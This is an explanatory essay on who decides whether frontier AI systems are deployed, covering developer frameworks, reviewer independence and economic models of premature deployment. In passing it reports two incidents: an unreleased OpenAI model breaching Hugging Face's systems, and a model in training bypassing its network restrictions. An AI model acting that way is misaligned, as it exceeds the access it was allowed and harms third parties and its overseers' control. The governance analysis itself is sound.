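# Independent review of AI deployment decisions and the reviewer's time horizon

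## Who decides today whether an AI system is deployed?

Independent review of AI deployment means that a person or body assesses an AI system without being controlled by those who gain from it. A public regulator reviews new medicines and new types of aircraft, and nobody may sell them until the regulator approves them. The most capable AI systems mostly reach users without such approval. The company that trains a system also tests it, judges the results, and chooses when to release it and to whom. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), Kumari reported that much of the testing still took place inside developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although technology companies had themselves called for independent assessment.

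An outside reviewer is supposed to correct two kinds of mistake. Premature deployment means deploying a system when society would have done better to wait for more evidence or stronger safeguards. Excessive deployment means deploying it more widely than is best for society, given what people know at the time. For example, a model may be suitable for a hundred vetted laboratories but not for the general public. Even a careful developer can make either mistake, because part of the harm from a bad release falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Economists call such a cost or benefit to outsiders an externality. Reviewers can also make a false approval, which allows a deployment that should have been stopped, or a false rejection, which stops one that should have gone ahead and deprives everyone it would have helped.

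### Kinds of deployment, and which of them a developer can take back

Deployment usually begins with internal deployment, when a developer's own staff start using a model. They can give it a great deal of access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report of November 2026, describes OpenAI employees connecting models to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A developer may then give access to selected customers whose identity and purposes it has checked, and later to the public through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that make up the model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it.

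A developer can switch off a model, limit it to fewer users or add a safeguard as long as the model runs only on computers the developer controls. OpenAI has built a stop control that, according to IT之家, ends further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of the order. But these measures can't undo a leak of secret information, or stop an attacker who has already learned enough from the model to continue without it. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as customers build products on it and come to depend on it.

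Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The harder a step is to reverse, the more a decision-maker can gain by waiting for more evidence. This gain, called the option value of waiting, is small for a trial with fifty customers and large for publishing a model's weights.

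An AI system can also cause harm before any of these steps. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A check just before public release would have come too late to prevent that breach.

After release, other people also make deployment decisions. A hospital or bank that connects a model to its records decides what the model may do there. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that final authority over such actions belongs with the organisation that authorises them and bears the consequences, but accepts that developers should keep strong authority over the release of the most capable models. Wang is promoting a technical scheme for recording these decisions and so has an interest in the argument, but the distinction between releasing a model and authorising its actions is sound. It matters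 most for excessive deployment, because how widely a model is eventually used depends on thousands of separate choices, and the developer makes only the earliest of them.

### One decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in an area if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a route without ready precedent. The rules apply to every frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) that OpenAI plans to release, to some agents that only its employees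 use, and to changes such as publishing a model's weights.

Suppose OpenAI has trained such a model and wants to sell it. Staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. Who these staff are came into dispute in 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

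The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, which may include laboratory experiments, outside evaluators, or red-teaming (attempts by experts to make the model do harm). If the model has reached the High threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, requests more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stricter conditions.

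At OpenAI, the decision is made by "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who also accepts the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group only advises. The leadership appoints its chair and members for one-year terms and may act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision where necessary. The people who would suffer any severe harm have no part in the procedure, and the chief executive accepts the risk on their behalf.

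OpenAI commits to working with third-party evaluators when it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The advisory group may also seek independent expert opinions. The rules do not require an outsider's consent for any release. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

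These rules date from April 2025. They required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to revise the document before any model reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026. On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers compliance with Californian and European law, but OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

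OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The advisory group "may" review the resulting determinations and the board committee "may" oversee them, which leaves open how many either body sees.

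Internal processes do sometimes restrain a company. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it wanted more time to meet its safety standards. After a model in training bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Both steps set back OpenAI's work, but the company itself judged how much caution was enough.

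### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works under a Responsible Scaling Policy. Wang summarises it as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approvals, with external review in some cases, and concludes that the company makes the decisions about escalation and deployment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards fell short. Testing at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is also in-house. Kumari describes automated assessments of the Gemini models alongside manual red-teaming by specialist teams.

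*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, and gives quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

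The median score for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice already documented in the industry on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, and this gap was wider than in any other area. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described a role like a chief risk officer in any detail, though G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. OpenAI's document is clearer than most on this point because it names the chief executive.

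These percentages measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The scoring checks whether a commitment is present but doesn't test its quality. The standard is also demanding. Siméon Campos, one of the co-authors, had helped propose it earlier, and the paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Some of the texts have changed since. These objections weaken the overall ranking more than the finding about governance, because a company can name a decision-maker or appoint an auditor without any new science.

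Laws have begun to rely on these frameworks, which developers still write themselves. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework.

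### Independence and power

Reviewers differ in their independence from the developer and in their power to act on a bad finding, and a reviewer can have a lot of one and little of the other.

An internal safety team depends for its jobs and budget on the management whose plans it assesses. A board committee is separate from management but is still part of the organisation. A paid outside assessor has a different employer but may depend on the developer for fees, access and future contracts. A public authority does not need a fee, but without legal powers it still needs the developer's cooperation to see a model at all. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, staff and documents. This access lets the assessor learn more but does not by itself give it any power.

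A reviewer has the least power when it can only tell the developer what it found. If it can also publish its findings, the developer faces more pressure, because customers, journalists and legislators can read them. A right to delay lets the reviewer postpone a release for a time, and a veto lets it block the release until it consents. Review is advisory if the developer may overrule it, and binding if the system may not go into use without the reviewer's approval.

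| Reviewer | Distance from the developer | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, appointed by the chief executive or a delegate | Recommends; leadership may decide without it |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Outside management, inside the organisation | The board may reverse a decision |
| Outside assessors working with OpenAI | Separate employer; OpenAI decides when to involve them | Supply evidence and opinion |
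| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Tests by voluntary agreement; cannot halt a release |

Of the reviewers in this table, the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the most independent of the developer, but it has no power to stop a deployment. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to mandate requirements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers this a defect, because voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the public assessment and the company's differ. Its members want a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. The main difficulty with a purely British remedy is that, as the committee's report notes, most of the leading models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China. A British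 veto could keep a model from British users, but it would do much less to stop a laboratory in California from using the model internally.

### How far ahead the reviewer looks

Even a fully independent reviewer with a veto must decide which consequences count. The reviewer's time horizon is the period over which they count a decision's benefits and harms. If *b*ₜ and *h*ₜ are the benefits and harms in year *t*, a reviewer with a horizon of *T* years compares the sum of the *b*ₜ with the sum of the *h*ₜ up to year *T* and ignores anything later. Suppose a system yields benefits worth 10 a year for five years and causes harm worth 60 in the fourth. A reviewer with a three-year horizon would count a net gain of 30, while one with a five-year horizon would count a net loss of 10. The harm is latent, meaning that the deployment causes it but it becomes visible only after a delay.

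"Time horizon" has another meaning in AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it for the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. METR's horizon measures what a model can do, while a reviewer's horizon is how far ahead the reviewer looks. Neither determines the other, so a model with a METR horizon of sixteen hours might come before a reviewer who looks ahead six months or thirty years.

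Developers' frameworks seldom state a horizon in years, but the choice of which risks to track can imply one. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the severe harm it could cause would be felt immediately once it occurred, or would be inevitable because no feasible remedy existed. A harm that built up over several years but could still be remedied would fail this test, however large it grew.

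## Why might a developer deploy too early or too widely?

A developer may deploy too early or too widely because other people bear the harm, because it fears that a rival will deploy first, because it gives little weight to what happens in later years, or because it is too sure that its system is safe. All four causes can lead to the same decision, but each needs its own remedy. For example, charging a developer for damage does little to restrain it if it is certain that its system will cause none.

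### Harm that falls on others

Society gains from the release of an AI system if the benefit is larger than the harm. A developer that receives half of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm gains as long as the harm is less than five times the benefit. It therefore has reason to release many systems that leave society worse off, even if it is patient, well informed and has no competitors.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that sells an AI system to households. Each new user slightly harms every household, for instance by making fraud easier or politics more polarised, and the developer suffers at most as much harm as one household. Society should release the system to everyone at once only if a user's benefit exceeds the total expected harm to the households and the developer, but the developer weighs that benefit only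 against the expected harm to itself. In a country of a million households, it would therefore tolerate about a million times as much expected harm as society would. Real companies also face lawsuits, bad publicity and objections from staff, so the true gap is much smaller, though limited liability, which caps a company's losses, widens it again for the largest harms.

Customers do not always hold the developer back either. They pay less for a product they know may harm them, but if they overlook the harm, as someone might who slowly loses a skill by leaving the work to a language model, they pay full price and the developer has no reason to hold back. The most harmful uses may also come first. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) point out in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms.

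Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it causes others. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax equal to the actual damage leads the developer to the socially best decision without any reviewer, if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks and the developer can pay.

### Fear that a rival deploys first

A developer in a race may deploy a system that it expects to do harm, including to itself, because it believes that a rival will otherwise deploy a similar one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical version of this argument, which he first circulated in December 2025. Two competitors are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. Whoever deploys it first is the leader and the other is the follower. The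 model has five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the AGI if it turns out to be safe.
- π is the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each competitor if it is not safe.
- *S* is the follower's share of the value, so the leader keeps 1 − *S*.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying.

The expected payoffs are then:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

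Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D*, the expected cost of catastrophe, is in both lines, because a global catastrophe hurts the follower as much as the leader. When a competitor asks whether leading is better than following, it subtracts the second line from the first and this term disappears. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is larger than *I*. The competitors therefore deploy once *V* reaches the threshold

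*V*\* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

The threshold does not contain *D*. Neither a disaster that costs a billion dollars nor one that ends civilisation changes the moment of deployment.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 10, the probability of safety is 80%, and a catastrophe means a loss of 500 for each side. The threshold is 10 / 0.8 = 12.5. If the AGI is worth 100, the leader expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −100. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 70. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 1,000, the payoffs become −130 and −200, and leading is still better by 70.

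In this example, a competitor with no rival would wait until the value reached 137.5, when its own expected payoff would become positive. A planner who counted the catastrophe's harm to both sides would wait until 262.5. Tan calls the range between the race threshold and the competitor's own break-even point the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because the break-even point rises and the race threshold does not change.

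The argument is weak because it compares leading only with following. If neither side deploys, both get zero, which in the example is better than −30 or −100. The harm a catastrophe would do is then the reason to prefer restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached this conclusion in a 2025 model that Tan discusses, finding that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, while in his the race is under way and each side takes the other's deployment for granted. The disagreement is therefore about what each competitor believes the other will do. *D* also cancels out only if the rival's system is as dangerous as one's own. If the rival would deploy a year later, after another year of safety research, holding back would reduce the risk, and *D* would again affect the decision.

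*D* also affects the decision if a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, but in the opposite direction. Suppose each developer believes that its own system would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. Each then thinks that deploying first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10% of 500, or 50. This is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing. A developer that fears catastrophe more therefore deploys sooner. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. At most one developer can be the most careful, so at least some of those who reason this way are wrong.

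This model fits a final race to AGI better than it fits an ordinary product release. OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, so the company itself expects to face this pressure. But several developers sell similar models at the same time, so coming second still has considerable value. OpenAI also stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 while its rivals carried on, which a company that expected the winner to take everything would be unlikely to do.

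If rivalry is the cause, a veto over one developer is a poor remedy because its rival deploys anyway and the risk remains. A rule has to bind all competitors or make losing less bad. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 48% of it to raise the race threshold to the planner's. He also considers having developers post money in advance that they could forfeit. Independent audits that show each rival's progress would reduce the pressure to rush while everyone is far from AGI. Near the end, they could increase it, since a competitor that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

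### Short planning horizons and overconfidence

Revenue from a release begins at once, but latent harm and the evidence a delay would provide both come later. A developer that needs to raise money this year, or whose managers expect to leave before the harm appears, gives these later consequences too little weight. The remedy is to make the decision-maker accountable for the consequences in later years. A larger fine in the present year would not help, because the harm has not yet appeared.

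Overconfidence is a mistake about facts, and experts disagree so much about AI that honest mistakes are likely. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, and Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think such warnings are overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. A developer that agrees with LeCun expects to pay almost nothing under a tax on damage, so the tax hardly affects its decision. The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the damage the regulator expects. But to correct the developer's decisions fully, the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is, and developers will pretend to be worried if that lowers the charge.

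Overconfidence can cause premature deployment even if developers judge correctly on average, because when any one of them can deploy alone, the most optimistic decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues named this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

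| Cause | What the developer gets wrong | A remedy that fits | A remedy that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | Leaves out most of the harm | A charge for damage, or a decision-maker who counts everyone | Better information for the developer alone |
| Rivalry | Nothing, if the rival really will deploy | A rule for all competitors, or a shared prize | A veto over one developer |
| Short horizon | Gives later years too little weight | Rewards and penalties that depend on later results | A larger penalty for immediate harm |
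| Overconfidence | Underestimates the chance of harm | Testing, and a judge with different beliefs | A charge the developer expects never to pay |

### The right pace if society learns by waiting

Judging whether a deployment is too early requires some idea of the right time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, after which it does more harm than good wherever people use it, and some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about this risk simply by waiting. The probability of disaster falls with every year in which none occurs, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

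The best policy is to let a sector switch once its extra output now is worth more than the expected loss from being trapped later. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Adoption is slow for many years and then speeds up.

In their main example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%. It falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology at that point cannot give it up. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

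There are two reasons a better technology should spread more slowly. A more powerful system does more harm in the wrong hands. Faster growth also gives future output more weight, so a society loses relatively little by starting late and has more to lose by getting trapped. In the example, which discounts the future at 4% a year, output forty years from now has about 92% of the weight of today's output if growth is 3.8%, but only 57% if growth is 2.6%.

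The effect takes time to appear. When I put the example's numbers into the adoption rule, the faster technology is slightly ahead after 20 years, used in about 5% of sectors against 3% for the slower one, because it has improved more on the old technology. After 40 years the slower technology is well ahead, in more than 75% of sectors against about 30%.

Companies in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the likely damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The 40 and 60 years depend on their assumptions and are not forecasts. They chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, and assumed that damage would be between one and five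 times a sector's output. They also warn that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse, or if people learn about the technology by using it.

### The right pace if society learns by deploying

Many people in the industry believe that they learn about AI mainly through its use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that for the risks of AI "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines when this is right.

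His model has two periods. Full deployment brings a benefit *b* in each period, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner believes the technology is harmful with probability *p* and gives the second period a weight δ between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

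If deployment can be reversed, the planner should deploy fully as long as

*p* < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

and otherwise not at all. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own proof leads to the plus.) Take a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9 on the second period. Without any learning, deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to about 39%. The planner accepts an expected loss now in order to find out whether to continue.

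If deployment cannot be reversed, what a planner learns from it may come too late to use. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who could not learn would deploy fully, but one who can learn should deploy to about 69% of the economy and wait for the result. At 26%, the first planner would not deploy at all, while the second should deploy to about 47%. Gans compares learning from deployment with "lab learning", in which tests reveal the harm without public use, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how the chance to learn changes how much it is best to deploy in the first period. An optimist here is a planner who would deploy even without the chance to learn, and a pessimist is one who would not.

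| How society learns | Deployment can be reversed | Deployment cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By deploying | More | Less for an optimist, more for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Whether a developer should wait depends on whether tests before release can detect the particular harm and whether anyone can undo the deployment afterwards. Tests can show whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they are much worse at showing how millions of pupils will change the way they study once they have it. This limitation is a reason to deploy and watch when the system runs on the developer's own servers, but a much weaker reason when the weights are published, because the developer can't recall the copies.

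Gans's formulas also show that a short planning horizon can reduce deployment as well as increase it. If deployment is irreversible, an impatient optimist deploys more because they give less weight to being unable to reverse it later. At a 20% chance of harm, cutting the weight on the second period from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the best first-period deployment from 69% to about 83%. A pessimist deploys only to learn, so an impatient pessimist deploys less because they give less weight to the later benefit of learning. At a 26% chance of harm, the same cut lowers deployment from 47% to about 45%. If deployment is reversible, the cut lowers the highest chance of harm that the planner would accept from 39% to about 33%.

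### Testing on a few users first

Guerreiro and colleagues consider a middle option, in which the developer gives the system to a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it widely. They assume that the release can be reversed and that the first users provide the most information. The chance of learning something useful from *m* users is (*m*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that would make this certain and α is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a test with 100 users has a 10% chance of producing useful information, and one with 2,500 users has a 50% chance.

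Even without regulation, developers in the model sometimes run such tests, because they want to avoid a product that hurts them. But they test too rarely and on too many people, because the harm that test users do to others costs the developer little. The proposed remedy is approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the system may go straight to everyone or must begin with a test, and limits the number of test users. After seeing the results, it permits a wide release or orders a withdrawal. It doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is, because the limit applies regardless. This also works if the developer could not pay for the damage. The paper's example of such a test is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, though Anthropic set the limits itself.

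The claim that this policy is the best possible depends on whose beliefs count. The model uses the regulator's estimate of the risk to measure society's welfare, and it assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator is too fearful and the developer is right, the policy delays or blocks a good product, yet this still counts as a success in the model. The model also leaves out regulators who serve the industry or themselves. A short test may miss latent harm, which the model allows for by assuming that some uncertainty always remains after the test.

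### Speed limits

A developer usually learns about its system before the regulator does, and need not share what it learns. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask which rule would work best if the regulator had no idea what the developer might learn. They assume that development cannot be undone and that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. They find that the rule with the best worst-case outcome is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge up to a set level of development, and a ban on going beyond it. Below that limit, the regulator can let the developer respond to its own discoveries, because any news bad enough to make the developer stop would have made the regulator stop too.

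The strict limit guards against what the paper calls "weak optimism". If disasters are rare but enormous, each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident. The developer may then be confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would not be. A tax that rises steadily with the scale of development does not solve this, and the resulting losses to society can be unbounded. The regulator may raise the limit only when its own evidence improves.

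*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) combines learning by deploying with learning by waiting. Information grows with both the scale of the technology and time, and some side effects become visible only when many people have used a system for long enough. The model assumes that scale can't be reduced once it has increased. It also assumes that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and either gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

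The resulting policy is an "adaptive speed limit", a ceiling on scale at each date that the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the ceiling by working out how far it would go if it controlled the technology itself. The developer may stay below the ceiling without penalty, and society benefits if it does so because it knows something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. They also prove that, for technologies with a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give way can act to make that happen.

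Such a ceiling on AI deployment might allow a developer to release a model to fifty vetted customers this quarter and to a thousand the next if nothing alarming happens. Because it controls how many people use a system and when, it addresses deployment that is too wide as well as too early. The time spent below the ceiling can also be used to build defences. But the regulator must be able to measure the scale of deployment and enforce the limit, and the paper does not settle where the limits should be or who should set them.

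### When deployment is too slow

Most of these models can hardly show a developer being too cautious, because they let outsiders bear harm but not receive benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a company keeps the whole value of what it produces, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer charges each user the full value of the product. In reality, some benefits do reach outsiders, as when competitors copy a good idea or researchers build on a discovery they did not pay for. If a developer collected 10% of the benefits of a medical system and had to pay for half of the harm, it would abandon any release whose harm was more than a fifth of its benefit. As Gans notes, economists who study innovation have usually worried that new technologies spread too slowly.

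A company that deploys first and discovers a fault bears much of the cost, while other companies learn from it for free. When deployment is reversible and using a system is the best way to learn about it, society may benefit from more early trials than companies would choose to run.

Companies also limit deployment when they would suffer the harm themselves. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to use AI in its own work and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but if the firm also gives it wider access to data and systems, a break-in does more damage. In one numerical example, the firm's best level of deployment falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9.[^1] This may be relevant to internal deployment at AI developers, which could lose a great deal in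 a break-in. The model does not show that firms are too cautious. When a break-in also hurts outsiders, limiting deployment benefits society in more cases than it benefits the firm.

Regulation can add to the delay, sometimes before it takes effect. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Tan argues that society should still err on the side of delay, because delay would only postpone the gains from AGI, while a catastrophe would be final. This argument is persuasive when the risk is extinction, but much less so for ordinary releases, where the worst outcome is limited and a patient who dies waiting for a treatment cannot benefit from it later.

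### How could anyone tell that a release was premature?

A release is premature if delaying it would have been better. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious fault, *q* the chance that three more months of testing would find it, *H* the harm that finding it would prevent, and *B* the benefits lost by waiting. Waiting is better if *p* × *q* × *H* is larger than *B*. If *p* = 10%, *q* = 50%, *H* = 400 and *B* = 10, waiting prevents an expected harm of 20 and loses benefits of 10, so an immediate release is premature. But there is a 90% chance that the system has no serious fault, in which case the release goes well and the developer seems to have been right.

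A bad outcome is also weak evidence that the developer released too early. If further testing was very unlikely to find the fault (*q* close to zero), waiting would only have postponed the harm. A fair judgement has to rest on what the developer knew, or could easily have found out, on the day of release. Good evidence of a premature release would be an unresolved internal warning, a relevant test due to finish the following week, or a nearly ready safeguard that would have prevented the harm. Most of this evidence is in the developer's own files.

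Guerreiro and colleagues point out that social damage may be difficult to quantify and to trace to a particular model or developer. If fraud increases after five companies release similar systems, no single release clearly caused it. Some of the harm may also not have appeared yet when people judge a decision. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July. It shows how much such a judgement depends on when it is made, though one breach doesn't prove that the pause would have been right.

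The reasons for deploying too early or too widely would be easier to identify from many releases than from one. If developers recorded before each release how likely they thought particular harms were, an outsider could later compare these forecasts with events. Developers would appear overconfident if harms they rated 1% likely happened in 10% of cases. If they regularly moved releases earlier after a rival's announcement, that would suggest rivalry was a cause. If they took more care to prevent harm to customers than equally likely harm to strangers, that would suggest they leave harm to others out of their decisions. Comparing forecasts with events would not work for rare catastrophes, because nobody can wait for enough of them to happen.

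[^1]: In this case, the size of breach losses is 4 and the firm's organisational readiness is 5. Once the firm has chosen its best security spending, deployment is θ + 6 − 2√(4θ), where θ is capability.

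## When does an independent reviewer decide better than the developer?

An independent reviewer can usually count the harm to everyone, while the developer counts mainly its own share. But the reviewer is usually more likely to misjudge the system than the developer, which built it. Whether society gains by moving the decision to the reviewer depends on how the benefit of counting all the harm compares with the added risk of error, and on how the developer behaves once it knows that someone else will decide.

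### Two thresholds for the same system

Suppose a system brings society a benefit *B* if it is safe and a harm *H* if it is dangerous, and let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. Deployment is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pH*, which means

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

A developer that receives the whole benefit but bears only a share *s* of the harm makes the same comparison with *sH* in place of *H*. It deploys if

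*p* < *B* / (*B* + *sH*)

If *B* = 1, *H* = 99 and *s* = 0.1, society's threshold is 1% and the developer's is 1 / 10.9, or about 9.2%. Both would release a system with a 0.5% chance of danger and hold back one with a 20% chance. They disagree only about systems with a chance between 1% and 9.2%, so a well-informed developer needs correcting only there. Overconfidence widens this range, because a developer that thinks every danger is half as likely as it is would deploy systems with a true chance of up to about 18%.

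A reviewer with a veto can stop a release but cannot order one, so a veto does not help when a developer is too cautious because it receives little of the benefit.

### How often the reviewer can afford to be wrong

Now suppose 100 systems await a decision, with the same *B*, *H* and *s*. Ninety of them have a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so each is worth 0.999 − 0.099 = 0.9 to society. The other ten have a 5% chance, so each is worth 0.95 − 4.95 = −4. Both probabilities are below the developer's threshold, so it deploys all 100 systems, for a total value of 81 − 40 = 41.

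A perfect reviewer would approve only the ninety, for a total of 81. A reviewer who misjudges each system with probability *e* approves a share 1 − *e* of the good ones and a share *e* of the risky ones, so the total is

81(1 − *e*) − 40*e* = 81 − 121*e*

The reviewer's total is higher than the developer's 41 only if *e* is below about 33%. If only two of the 100 systems are risky, the developer's total rises to 80.2 and the reviewer's becomes 88.2 − 96.2*e*, so the reviewer does better only if *e* is below about 8%.

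| Who decides | Total value, 10 risky systems | Total value, 2 risky systems |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Reviewer, never wrong | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Reviewer, wrong 5% of the time | 75.0 | 83.4 |
| Reviewer, wrong 10% of the time | 68.9 | 78.6 |
| Reviewer, wrong 30% of the time | 44.7 | 59.3 |
| Reviewer, wrong 40% of the time | 32.6 | 49.7 |

Let *G* be the total value of the systems that should be deployed and *L* the total loss from those that should not. The reviewer does better than a developer that deploys everything if the reviewer's error rate *e* is below *L* / (*G* + *L*). The reviewer therefore has to be very accurate when most products are harmless, but can make more errors when most are dangerous.

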